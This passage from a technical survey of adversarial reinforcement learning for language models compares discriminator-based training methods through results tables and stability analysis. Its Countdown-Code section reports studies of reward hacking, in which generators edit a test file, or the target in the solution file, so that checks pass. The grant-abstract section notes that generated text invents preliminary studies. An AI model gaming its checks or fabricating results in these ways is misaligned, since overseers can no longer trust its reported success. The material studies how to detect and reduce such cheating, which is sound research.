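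The training records show how two of the versions failed. The discriminator without written reasoning called a tie every time, so the generator had nothing to learn from. That result depends partly on the tie reward, because a discriminator that can't tell the answers apart does best to call a tie. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a discriminator without reasoning would fail if it had no tie option and its label probability were used as the reward. With pointwise judgment, the generator's reward varied widely from step to step, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the missing demonstration.

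In the full method, the discriminator settled into calling a tie about 70% of the time. The generator got only 41% of the test problems right, so many of those ties were probably between a right answer and a wrong one. This may partly explain the gap between RARO and the verifier.

### One model in both roles

Sharing weights saves memory, since developers don't have to train a second model. RARO puts generated answers and verdicts into the same training batch and adjusts how much each counts. On DeepMath, the discriminator's loss had eight times the weight of the generator's. A training step took 330 seconds, compared with 250 for training with a verifier. On Countdown, a step took 310 seconds, compared with 270 with a verifier, and RARO also needed more steps because the discriminator had to learn its task first.

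A simpler way to share weights is the self-generative adversarial model SGALM, which Wu and colleagues published in February 2026. It shows one language model four examples from a dataset and has it write a new one, including the question and the answer. The same model then gets a single example, real or generated, and has to reply "Real" or "Fake". The score is the probability of "Real" divided by the combined probability of the two words. Training alternates between improving the model's classification and raising the scores of its generated examples. During each update, a fixed copy of the model handles the other role, so the model can't make classification easier by writing worse examples.

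Wu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on three small datasets: about 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 1,100 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, and 120 short programming tasks from MBPP. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with standard errors between 1 and 2 points.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 48.0 | 72.4 |
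| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6 | 51.4 | 71.6 |
| SGALM, classification updates only | 69.8 | 49.2 | 73.2 |
| SGALM, generation updates only | 70.6 | 52.6 | 73.5 |
| SGALM, separate models | 72.7 | 51.7 | 76.3 |
| SGALM, one shared model | 72.7 | 53.0 | 75.1 |

SGALM improved on the untrained model by 2.7 to 5.0 points. Training the model only to classify also improved it slightly, but the gain on each dataset was about the size of the standard error. Wu and colleagues take this gain as a sign that learning to recognize good examples helps a model answer questions. Separate generator and discriminator models matched SGALM on GSM8K, did worse on ARC-Challenge and did better on MBPP, but took about twice the resources to train.

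Neither SGALM nor RARO shows a clear difference in accuracy between shared and separate weights. The main drawback of sharing weights is that it ties the discriminator's size to the generator's.

### RAL: a separate and larger discriminator

In October 2026, Bou and colleagues published reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), which keeps the generator and discriminator separate so they can differ in size. The discriminator, called a judge, reads the prompt and one final answer. It isn't given the generator's reasoning or a demonstration, and it writes no reasoning of its own. It replies A or B, and the probability of A is the generator's only reward for the task, except that an answer in the wrong format gets zero. The discriminator trains with the standard cross-entropy loss, and RAL skips some of its updates when the discriminator becomes too accurate.

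Bou and colleagues first used three tasks that a program can check, but did not use the program's results to train RAL. One was multiplying two four-digit numbers. Another was Countdown-Code, a version of Countdown in which the generator writes its expression into a small program. The third was converting a SMILES string, a molecule written as text, into a chemical formula, which requires the generator to work out the hydrogen atoms that the string leaves out. For example, ethanol is CCO in SMILES and C2H6O as a formula.

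The generators were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, one for each task. The Countdown-Code column gives the average reward from the checking program, which awards 1 for a correct solution and 0.2 for a readable but wrong one. The other columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | SMILES-to-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.449 | 94.5 |
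| Verifier | 93.8 | 0.858 | 67.9 |
| Verifier and discriminator of the generator's size | 92.5 | 0.854 | 77.6 |
| RAL, discriminator of the generator's size | 86.1 | 0.718 | 77.3 |
| RAL, larger discriminator | 94.9 (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 81.6 (32B) |

With a larger discriminator, RAL matched the verifier on the first two tasks to within the margins of error. It needed more training steps because the discriminator had to learn what a correct answer was. On Countdown-Code, the smaller discriminators stopped helping or made the generator worse as training continued. The discriminator with 14 billion parameters came close to the verifier, and the one with 32 billion matched it after about 4,000 steps.

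On the chemistry task, RAL clearly beat the verifier. Bou and colleagues suggest that its continuous scores explain the difference. A verifier gives no training signal when all eight answers in a GRPO group are wrong, whereas a discriminator can still score a formula with one hydrogen too many above one that is wrong throughout. They support this explanation by showing that far more groups provided a training signal under RAL. Larger discriminators' scores also tracked the size of an error more closely on multiplication and Countdown-Code.

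Supervised fine-tuning did best on the chemistry task, 13 points ahead of RAL, probably because a model can learn to convert the string to the formula without intermediate reasoning. On the multiplication task, the demonstrations contain only the product, so supervised fine-tuning taught the model to write it without any working, and the model got nearly every problem wrong. RAL's generator could reason first, so that comparison measures the value of reasoning as well as that of the discriminator. Supervised fine-tuning takes much less compute, so it is worth trying before building an adversarial setup, even for tasks that appear to need reasoning.

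### How large the discriminator should be

When RAL's discriminator was the same size as the generator, it raised the generator's performance on Countdown-Code well above supervised fine-tuning. Damani and colleagues also trained a generator solely on the score of a discriminator the same size, but found no meaningful gain in accuracy on their own version of Countdown-Code or on fixing bugs. One possible reason for the difference is that the prompt for RAL's discriminator listed the rules of the game, so it had less to learn from examples. The two studies also used different models and demonstrations.

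Other results on size are mixed. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) reports, without giving figures, that a discriminator smaller than the generator soon learned to rely on shortcuts. Raychev and colleagues found substantial benefits from larger preference judges, including some larger than the generator. But in GAD, Ye and colleagues saw no benefit from a discriminator larger than the generator, perhaps because recognizing GPT-5-Chat's replies to everyday prompts takes less capacity than checking arithmetic.

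*EvoLM* (2026) is a clearer counterexample. It used frozen judges of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to score an 8-billion-parameter generator's answers against written criteria. The larger judges were more accurate, but training with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge produced the best generator, which averaged 69.3%, compared with 66.5% to 69.0% for generators trained with larger judges. This may be because the larger judges handled vague criteria better, which left less pressure on the model writing the criteria to make them precise. The result may not hold for discriminators, because EvoLM's judges didn't train against the generator, but it shows that accuracy on a fixed test isn't enough to choose a scorer. A short training run with each candidate size is a better guide.

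### Writing grant abstracts

Bou and colleagues then applied RAL to writing the abstract of a research grant proposal from its title, a task that no program can check. The demonstrations were about 20,000 abstracts of projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded in the 2026 fiscal year. The generator had 32 billion parameters and the discriminator had 235 billion. For this task, RAL also mixed past answers into the discriminator's training and took rewards from a slowly updated copy of the discriminator.

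In the test, an evaluator saw a title with one real and one generated abstract and had to say which was generated. If the two were indistinguishable, evaluators would choose wrongly half the time. The human evaluators all had or were studying for a PhD in a biomedical field. The five model evaluators were two versions of Claude, two of Gemini and one of GPT. The table shows how often evaluators chose wrongly, with 95% margins of error where Bou and colleagues give them.

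| Source of the generated abstract | Human evaluators | Model evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% ± 9 | 35% ± 8 |
| Same generator before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not tested | 4% ± 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% ± 9 | 1% ± 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% ± 8 | 1% ± 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% ± 7 | 0% ± 3 |

The model evaluators' results are the stronger evidence that training worked. Their error rate rose from almost nothing to 35%, though they still identified about two-thirds of RAL's abstracts. The human evaluators did no better than guessing on RAL's abstracts, but they had also found the untrained generator's abstracts hard to spot, and the 11-point difference could be due to chance. Bou and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT, Claude or Gemini for this task, so these models' results may reflect that more than any weakness in writing about science.

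A convincing abstract may also describe a poor research plan. The generator received only a title, yet one of its abstracts, on acute kidney injury, reports successful preliminary studies in mice. Real proposals often describe such results, so the discriminator rewards text that describes them, whether or not the studies exist. Bou and colleagues propose giving both models real research results in future work.

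### Why pointwise judgment failed in RARO and worked in RAL

Discriminator size is one of several differences that could explain why the two methods got opposite results with pointwise judgment. RARO's discriminator had 1.5 billion parameters in the experiment where pointwise judgment did badly, while RAL's best results came from discriminators with 4 to 235 billion. But size can't be the whole explanation, because RAL's generator reached 86% on multiplication with a pointwise discriminator of only 0.6 billion parameters. Multiplication may be easier to judge than the problems in DeepMath.

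The form of the reward may matter as much. RARO sampled a written verdict and turned it into a reward of 0 or 1, so two equally good answers could get opposite rewards by chance. RAL used the label probability, which avoids this noise. Sampled verdicts would produce the kind of high variance that Cai and colleagues saw in their pointwise version, but an unreliable discriminator could too.

Separate weights are another possible cause. In RARO, the generator and discriminator share weights, so an update that improves the generator also changes the discriminator and could make its scores less steady. However, accuracy fell slightly when Cai and colleagues gave the two separate weights. They tested this with pairwise judgment, and the effect could differ for a pointwise discriminator.

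The studies also differ in their generation of Qwen models, their tasks and their safeguards against instability, and no experiment isolates any of these factors. Replacing the sampled verdict in RARO's pointwise version with a label probability would test the effect of the continuous reward. Running RAL on DeepMath with discriminators of several sizes would test the effect of size.

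## Choosing what the discriminator reads and adding a correctness check

A discriminator's training labels record only whether each answer is a demonstration or came from the generator, so the discriminator can use any difference between the two sets to tell them apart. If the demonstrations average 300 tokens and the generator's answers average 450, it can score well by estimating length, which is easier to learn than recognizing a clear explanation. It then rewards the generator for writing shorter answers, whether or not the explanations improve. Developers can limit this by choosing what the discriminator reads. If they have a verifier, they can also withhold the reward from answers that fail it.

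### Shortcuts

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied such shortcuts in simulated robots that learn from camera images. They argue that the problem grows as the robot improves, because the relevant differences between it and the expert shrink and the discriminator has to rely on irrelevant ones. In one block-lifting task, the standard adversarial method worked, but it failed when two extra blocks were on the table.

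Their remedy uses the opening frames of each recording, before the robot has done anything. These frames show no skill, so a discriminator that can distinguish the expert's from the robot's must be relying on cues unrelated to skill. Whenever its accuracy on these frames reaches 50%, training pushes it to unlearn those cues.

If a discriminator relies on a shortcut such as the lighting or where a block starts, a robot can't change those features, so its reward mostly becomes uninformative. A language model can act on a shortcut because it controls every token of its answer. Damani and colleagues saw this when they trained a discriminator on the full text of stories. The discriminator relied heavily on length, and the length of the generator's stories swung widely during training. A likely cause is overshoot, where the generator's stories become so short that the discriminator identifies them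 by their shortness and the reward starts to favor longer ones.

### Selecting features

Damani and colleagues let developers define a function $\phi$ that extracts chosen features $z=\phi(y)$ from an answer. The discriminator sees only $z$, so it compares the generator with

$$\rho(z\mid x)=\sum_{y:\,\phi(y)=z}\rho(y\mid x),$$

the total probability of all demonstrator answers that have those features. Two answers with the same features get the same score. Even a perfect match therefore covers only what $\phi$ keeps.

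For stories, $\phi$ was a summary by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with up to three sentences each on plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. Training on summaries was steadier than training on full stories and reached a higher reward from the judge that compared the results with human stories. But Gemini was prompted to assess coherence and originality rather than only describe the stories, so the discriminator can also separate the two sets by Gemini's opinion of their quality.

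PARED, the method of Wiliński and colleagues, reduces each answer to eight numbers. Two are helpfulness and harmlessness grades from the model Gemma 3 27B, five measure how much of the answer belongs to each of five topics, and one is length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. Its 44 weights are few enough for developers to inspect.

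Inspection revealed that the generator could raise its score by writing longer answers. The generator was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, already fine-tuned on 4,000 GPT-5.1 answers written for adults or for children, and each audience had its own discriminator. In the adult discriminator, the weights on length and its square imply that lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies its odds of being classified as a demonstration by more than ten, ignoring the terms that multiply length by other features. With frozen discriminators, the generator's average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then, a demonstration outscored a generated answer in only about 8% of random pairs. With co-trained discriminators, average length stayed near 648 tokens, and demonstrations scored higher in about 54% of pairs.

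Wiliński and colleagues then removed length from the features. The table shows the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the trained generator's answer to the original model's.

| Generator at the start | With length, frozen | With length, co-trained | Without length, frozen | Without length, co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.0 | 72.1 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
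| After supervised fine-tuning | 58.1 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 84.6 |

With length removed from its input, a frozen discriminator did almost as well as a co-trained one. Removing the right feature can therefore provide much of the benefit of co-training, but developers have to know which feature to remove. Co-training suppressed the shortcut without anyone having to identify it, though it recovered only part of the loss for the generator that started from the original model.

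A short list of features also limits what the generator can learn from the demonstrations. If GPT-5.1 habitually admits uncertainty, PARED can pass that habit on only as far as it affects the grades, topics or length. The grades come from a judge model, so Wiliński and colleagues tested how much the demonstrations add by training on the average of the two grades alone. The discriminator's benefit depended on the generator. When training started from the supervised fine-tuned model, the generator trained on grades alone won 73.8% of comparisons, against 85.8% for PARED. The two methods were level when it started from the original model, and grades alone did better with a fine-tuned Gemma generator, by 75.9% to 61.8%.

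Many demonstrations, such as programmers' bug fixes, contain no reasoning. If the discriminator read the generator's reasoning, it could identify generated answers just by checking whether reasoning was present. It would score them all near zero, and the generator could raise its score only if it stopped reasoning. VARL therefore removes the reasoning before the discriminator reads the answer, as RARO and RAL do. The reasoning then affects the reward only through the answer it leads to, so it doesn't have to resemble anything a demonstrator would write.

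### Multiplying the verdict by the discriminator's score

Verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL), which Damani and colleagues published in July 2026, is meant for tasks where a verifier exists but misses part of what developers want. A patch can pass every unit test and still replace a programmer's whole function with unfamiliar code. VARL's reward is

$$R(x,y)=v(x,y)\cdot D(\phi(y),x),$$

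where $v$ is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. The plain probability $D$ keeps the reward positive and bounded, for the reasons given earlier.

The generator and discriminator start as separate copies of one model, and the discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps. At each later step, the generator writes eight answers to each of 128 prompts, and the verifier checks them. GRPO then updates the generator using the product of the verifier's and discriminator's scores as the reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. The discriminator trains on demonstrations and on generated answers that passed the check. A replay buffer and a cap on its accuracy keep its training stable. Answers that fail get zero reward whatever their $D$, so the discriminator doesn't need to score them. If it trained on them, it could succeed by detecting wrong answers, which the verifier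 already does.

Multiplying the discriminator's score by the result of the correctness check matters most when a generator cheats to pass the check. Suppose a generator can edit its own test file and writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem. One is correct, three pass only because they changed the test, and four are wrong and leave the test unchanged. The discriminator has learned to detect the cheat, so it gives those three answers 0.02 and the other five 0.5. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average.

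| Answer | $v$ | $D$ | Product | Advantage | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.43 | 1.50 | +0.68 |
| Cheating (3) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 1.02 | +0.20 |
| Wrong (4) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.50 | −0.32 |

Adding the two scores makes the cheat more likely even though the discriminator has detected it, because passing the correctness check raises the total by more than the discriminator can lower it. Multiplying the scores instead makes the cheat less likely.

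A group with four cheating answers, four wrong ones and no correct one is a harder case. The product is only 0.02 higher for the cheating answers than for the wrong ones, so it barely changes the generator. But if GRPO divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.01 here, each cheating answer would get an advantage of +1. Leaving out this division therefore protects VARL when honest solutions are rare.

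Damani and colleagues compared the two ways of combining the scores. The choice made little difference on bug fixing, since a patch that stays close to the original program already looks more human. Multiplying worked substantially better on the task with an editable test file.

### Bug fixes and stories

The bug-fixing experiment used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each paired with a human-written fix, and 500 more for testing. The generator was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Damani and colleagues measured style by edit distance, the number of tokens that a fix inserts into or deletes from the faulty program.

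VARL raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the verifier alone, and its edit distances closely matched those of the human fixes. The generator trained on the verifier alone tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite being prompted not to. Supervised fine-tuning and training on the discriminator alone produced small edits but did little for accuracy. Demonstrations show that the edits should be small, but the discriminator would have to infer whether a program runs correctly.

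One test program had two errors. It stored the result of a Python sorting command that returns nothing, and it used the wrong symbol for raising a number to a power. The supervised model corrected the symbol but missed the sorting error. The verifier-only model wrote a new program using a different method, but that program was also wrong. VARL's generator corrected both errors and left the rest of the program unchanged.

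The story experiment used 25,000 Reddit prompts with well-rated human stories, and the generator was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning. No program can check a story, so Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced the verifier and judged whether the generated story was better than the human one. The experiment therefore tested a discriminator combined with a preference judge. GPT-5.5 did the final evaluation with a different prompt, to reduce the chance of rewarding stories for matching the training judge's quirks.

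VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, still far below parity at 50%. Training on the judge alone scored slightly higher but made the stories less varied. More than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) attributes a similar loss of variety in music to rewarding coherence alone, and adds a discriminator to counter it.

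Damani and colleagues measured variety by having GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each method on 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. They computed the entropy of these labels and their total variation distance from the human ones, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency. A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The judge-only generator's excess of ominous stories alone puts its distance on tone above 0.4. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human mix. However, some of the features, including tone and wordiness, also appear in the summaries that the discriminator read, so this comparison partly measures what VARL trained the generator to match.

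Training on the discriminator alone kept the stories close to human-written ones but raised the win rate only slightly. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the win rate because its stories lost coherence and repeated themselves.

### A test file the generator can edit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which cheating is easy to commit and measure. The generator gets a Countdown problem as two Python files, a solution file and a test file. It should complete the solution file with an expression that reaches the target and return the test file unchanged. Training rewards the generator if the returned test passes, so it can also earn the reward by changing the test to accept anything. A separate check, not used in training, determines whether the expression solves the original problem.

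Fine-tuning on demonstrations can introduce the cheat. Only two of eight models trained by reinforcement learning without demonstrations learned to exploit the files. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which contained the cheat. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model cheated in 96% of its answers, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still almost never did.

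Damani and colleagues used a harder version, in which 10% of the demonstrations contain cheating. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 15,000 problems and tested it on 800. When trained on the editable test alone, the model cheated in more than 96% of its answers. With VARL, it cheated in about 1%, and its real accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with training on the true test. Supervised fine-tuning and the discriminator alone led to little cheating but also little improvement.

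VARL's generator began to cheat around step 30, but its cheating rate then fell back to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to associate it with the generator.

That explains why cheating fell, but not why it fell so far. When 10% of demonstrations cheat, the formula $D^*=\rho/(\rho+\pi)$ gives a cheating answer 0.17 if half of the generator's passing answers cheat, 0.50 if a tenth do and 0.91 if only a hundredth do. An ideal discriminator would therefore encourage cheating until the generator cheated as often as the demonstrations. The replay buffer may have prevented this, since it keeps cheating answers from around step 30 in the discriminator's training data after the generator has stopped writing them. No experiment tests this explanation, so developers shouldn't expect VARL to filter out a fault that the demonstrations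 share.

The 1% figure may also leave out one kind of cheating. Damani and colleagues detect cheating by running the returned solution file against the original test. But Khalifa and colleagues found that the same 3-billion-parameter model, trained without demonstrations, cheated by changing the target in the solution file. If the original test reads its target from that file, it would not detect this cheating.

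Simpler remedies work when developers can identify the cheats. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating demonstrations before supervised fine-tuning, which kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning and gave the highest real accuracy of any remedy they tried, about 78%. Penalizing edits to the files also worked, and this requires only a program that compares the files before and after. Strict instructions against editing the test stopped the cheating too, but real accuracy fell to zero. VARL has the advantage that nobody has to specify the cheat in advance. The two studies used models of different sizes, so their accuracy figures don't show which remedy is better.

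### Whether a KL penalty could do the same

A KL penalty also keeps a generator close to a model that has learned from demonstrations, without a discriminator. Damani and colleagues tried it with $\beta$ at 0, 0.001 and 0.01, starting from the supervised model and using only the verifier's reward. On Countdown-Code, all three generators cheated in more than 96% of their answers. On stories, a stronger penalty preserved more of the human style but limited the win rate. Even with the strongest penalty, the stories were less like human ones than VARL's were.

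Their explanation is that the penalty works token by token, while cheating is a property of the whole answer. An answer with an altered test can reuse most of the tokens and patterns the supervised model would have produced.

The penalties were also small. If the supervised model cheats in 1% of its answers, a generator that always cheats can have a KL divergence from it of $\log 100\approx4.6$. At $\beta=0.01$, the penalty is 0.046, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. A larger $\beta$ would increase the penalty, but the editable test gives honest and cheating answers the same reward, so the penalty would only preserve the supervised model's proportions of the two, as it does for any tied answers.

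Damani and colleagues expect VARL to discourage cheating only where the demonstrations show the desired behavior, and they don't claim that it will always prevent cheating. Their engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it. The choice of features strongly affects what the generator learns, and the method needs a verifier and a moderate number of demonstrations.

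### Judging whether reasoning is sound

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, presented at ICLR in 2026, also adds a discriminator to a correctness check, but its discriminator judges whether the reasoning is sound, which can differ from whether the generator wrote it. The discriminator should accept a valid step in an unusual style, even if it is obviously the generator's, and reject a false step that reads exactly like a demonstration.

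Labels for soundness are harder to get than labels for origin. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, they come at first from o4-mini, which judged pieces of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a tenth of the training problems. During joint training, the discriminator gets one reward when its verdicts match whether the final answer was right, and another for telling reference reasoning from the generator's. The second reward still depends on origin, so the two conflict when the generator writes a sound step that leads to a correct answer. The first reward is also noisy, because a solution can contain many sound steps and one mistake that makes the answer wrong.

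A program cuts the generator's reasoning at natural breaks into slices of roughly 320 tokens. For each slice, the discriminator writes a brief analysis and then a yes or no. The generator's reward is

$$R=m+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i,$$

where $m$ is 1 if the final answer is right, $s_i$ is 1 if the discriminator calls slice $i$ sound, and $n$ is the number of slices. A wrong answer with nine sound slices out of ten earns 0.9, and a right answer with four earns 1.4. Adding the scores lets the generator learn from a group in which every answer is wrong, where VARL's product would be zero throughout. The drawback is that a wrong answer with only sound slices earns as much as a right answer with none.

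The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator and a 7-billion-parameter generator distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows percentage accuracy on two years of the AIME mathematics exam, averaged over 30 runs.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Final-answer check only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With a frozen critic, no soundness training | 56.7 | 40.4 |
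| With a frozen discriminator, trained on o4-mini's labels | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Co-trained on agreement with the final answer | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Co-trained on origin | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Co-trained on both | 61.3 | 44.3 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 2.3 points of the 7.3-point gain on the 2024 exam, the frozen discriminator for another 2.3, and co-training for 2.7. Training the discriminator on origin helped 0.8 points more than training it on agreement with the final answer, but the exam has only 30 problems, so that difference is about a quarter of one problem.

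An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 43.7% to 53.7% on the 2024 exam. Both models improved on all seven mathematics benchmarks, though by as little as 0.5 points where accuracy was already 94%. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the Qwen model rose from 37.4% to 43.6%. These gains are measured against the models before training, so part of each may come from ordinary reinforcement learning.

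Accuracy on the 2024 exam was about 61% with slices of 320 to 800 tokens, but about 57% with slices of 160 or 1,440 tokens. Very short slices seldom contain an error and very long ones nearly always do, so the verdicts hardly vary in either case. Training took 19 hours when each verdict was limited to 128 tokens, compared with 16 hours for ordinary reinforcement learning. Removing the limit increased training time with verdicts to 43 hours without improving accuracy.

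The discriminator could also replace the final-answer check. In one run, the generator stopped after three slices and trained only on the discriminator's verdicts on those slices. It reached 57.7% on the 2024 exam in 6 hours, slightly above the 56.3% from ordinary reinforcement learning. This suggests the approach might be useful for problems such as proofs, which have no simple check, although the run used ordinary mathematics problems.

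In a further experiment, the discriminator learned to tell Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek's, and the generator was trained to produce reasoning like Gemini's. Ten human experts could pick out Gemini's reasoning in 82.3% of pairs before this training and 55.9% afterwards, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test did not measure whether the reasoning was correct.

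## How training becomes unstable and what repairs it

Co-training keeps the discriminator's reward up to date but makes training harder to control, because each generator update changes the answers the discriminator must recognize, and each discriminator update changes the reward. Runs can fail in several ways as a result, and fixing one failure can make another worse.

### A discriminator that becomes too accurate

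A discriminator that recognizes the generator's answers almost perfectly outputs nearly 0 for all of them, good and bad. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) analyzes this problem for image generators. If real and generated images barely overlap, a perfect discriminator exists, and its output stays the same when a generated image changes slightly. The generator then receives a zero gradient, so the feedback fades as the discriminator improves.

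Training a language model uses the value of the discriminator's score, not its gradient, but the training signal can still become weak. SeqGAN multiplied each update by the discriminator's raw output, so an answer that scored 0.001 barely changed the generator.

GRPO keeps the signal from vanishing when scores are close together, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.501, 0.502, 0.502 and 0.505 give the same advantages as the 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50 in the worked GAD update. But if the tiny differences are random errors, the generator gets a full-sized update in a random direction.

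Cui and colleagues prove that errors in the scores change the advantages roughly in proportion to the size of the errors divided by the group's standard deviation. They also prove that errors can't reverse the order of two answers if each error is less than half the smallest gap between different scores. This limit is 0.05 in the widely spread group but 0.0005 in the closely bunched group, where errors just above it can reverse an order.

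Developers can also leave out the division by the standard deviation, as RARO and VARL do. Cai and colleagues dropped it from RARO because they found it introduced bias. Without the division, the advantages in the bunched group are a hundred times smaller than in the spread group. This limits the harm from noise, but real differences also have little effect, so the problem of the vanishing signal returns.

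A discriminator can be highly accurate and still give useful feedback. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* recorded an average accuracy of 89% for GAD's discriminator in one run, yet GAD still improved its generators. The generator can learn as long as the discriminator also ranks the generator's better answers above its worse ones.

### Groups with little score spread

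GAD's loss compares each generated answer with the demonstration. It doesn't require the generated answers to score differently from one another, although GRPO learns only from those differences. In September 2026, Cui and colleagues showed that the loss can even be lower when the scores are equal. For example, if the demonstration scores 3 and two generated answers score −2 and 2, the average loss is 0.16. If both answers scored 0, their mean would be the same but the loss would fall to 0.05.

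This result applies to one group at a time, with the demonstration's score held fixed, so it doesn't mean that the loss always drives scores together. If the better answer shares features with demonstrations for other prompts, training on those prompts pushes its score up. Monitoring the discriminator's loss won't show when the spread in scores disappears. In a toy experiment, Cui and colleagues shrank the gaps between the answers' scores without changing their order. The loss didn't rise and sometimes fell, but noise reversed the order more often and the generator learned less.

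Throughout their 1,500-step GAD run, about 8.5% of groups had less than 15% of the overall spread, and about 15% of groups had less than 25% of it, so the problem isn't confined to the start of training.

Their remedy, groupwise reward geometry conditioning (GRGC), has two parts. The first is a calibration term in the discriminator's loss. It sorts the $N$ scores in a group and compares them with evenly chosen points from a normal distribution:

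$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(s_{(j)}-\bar{s}-q_j\big)^2,\qquad q_j=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{j-0.5}{N}\right).$$

Here $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th lowest score, $\bar{s}$ is the group's mean score, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. For four answers, the targets lie 1.15 and 0.32 below the mean and the same distances above it. The bunched group from the earlier example has a calibration loss of about 0.71, and a group with exactly the target spacing has a loss of zero. GRGC adds the calibration loss to the usual loss with a weight of 0.01.

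The second part changes the scores just before GRPO uses them. It standardizes the scores in each group, raises their absolute values to the power 1.5 while keeping their signs, and standardizes them again. For four answers with the target spacing, this changes the advantages from ±1.36 and ±0.38 to ±1.40 and ±0.20, so the best and worst answers count for slightly more and the middle ones for less.

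With GRGC, at most 1.9% of groups fell below the 15% threshold in any third of the run. In each of these groups, all eight answers were identical, so equal scores were correct. Cui and colleagues compared GRGC with GAD on four generators of 1 to 3 billion parameters and four test sets, using demonstrations from GPT-5-Chat. Qwen2.5-72B graded the answers. GRGC scored higher in all 16 comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.6 points (1.5 on average). It also scored higher in all 24 comparisons that used demonstrations from Doubao-Seed-2.0. GRGC's extra calculations added about 0.1% to the time per step.

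The next table shows what each part contributed to the score on the LMSYS test set, after one and two epochs of adversarial training.

| Training | 3B, one epoch | 3B, two epochs | 1.5B, one epoch | 1.5B, two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | 48.44 | 48.52 | 46.05 | 46.37 |
| Calibration only | 47.52 | 49.60 | 46.40 | 47.38 |
| Power only | 48.88 | 48.95 | 46.44 | 46.69 |
| Both | 50.19 | 50.27 | 47.36 | 47.70 |

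Calibration alone added about a point after two epochs, but after one epoch the larger generator still scored below plain GAD. The power step alone added less than half a point. Together, they gave nearly their full benefit after one epoch. A simpler calibration that controlled only the variance scored 46.83 with the smaller generator, so it gave more than half of the full method's gain over GAD.

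Extra sampling did not solve the problem. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with GAD, doubling the number of answers per prompt lowered the share of low-spread groups only from 8.0% to 6.8% and raised the score by 0.1 points. Doubling the number of prompts per update changed the share even less and slightly lowered the score.

GRPO already rescales every group's scores to the same spread, so stretching the scores can't help by itself. Calibration helps only if the discriminator meets the target by finding real differences between the answers. When eight different answers are equally good, the calibration term still pushes the discriminator to rank them, and the ranking will be arbitrary. Cui and colleagues found that after they added 10% noise, the top answer stayed on top in 91% of GRGC's groups and 80% of GAD's. An arbitrary ranking with wide gaps would also pass this test,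 so the higher grades are better evidence that the rankings carried information.

### Cycling

Even an optimal discriminator can make the generator cycle between answers. In the earlier example, where demonstrators give answer types A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a generator trained to convergence against a frozen discriminator gives only A. If the discriminator is then retrained to optimality, it outputs $0.6/(0.6+1)=0.375$ for A and 1 for B and C, which the generator no longer gives. The generator therefore moves to B or C, and the next retraining lowers the score of that answer, so the generator switches again.

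| Generator gives only | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.23 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |

Both models perform perfectly at every stage, but the generator never reaches 60%, 30% and 10% because it changes too much before the discriminator is updated.

A simplified model shows how much smaller steps help. Let the generator choose directly among the three types, let the reward be the log-odds of an optimal discriminator, and retrain that discriminator after every update. With a step size of $\eta$, the new probabilities are

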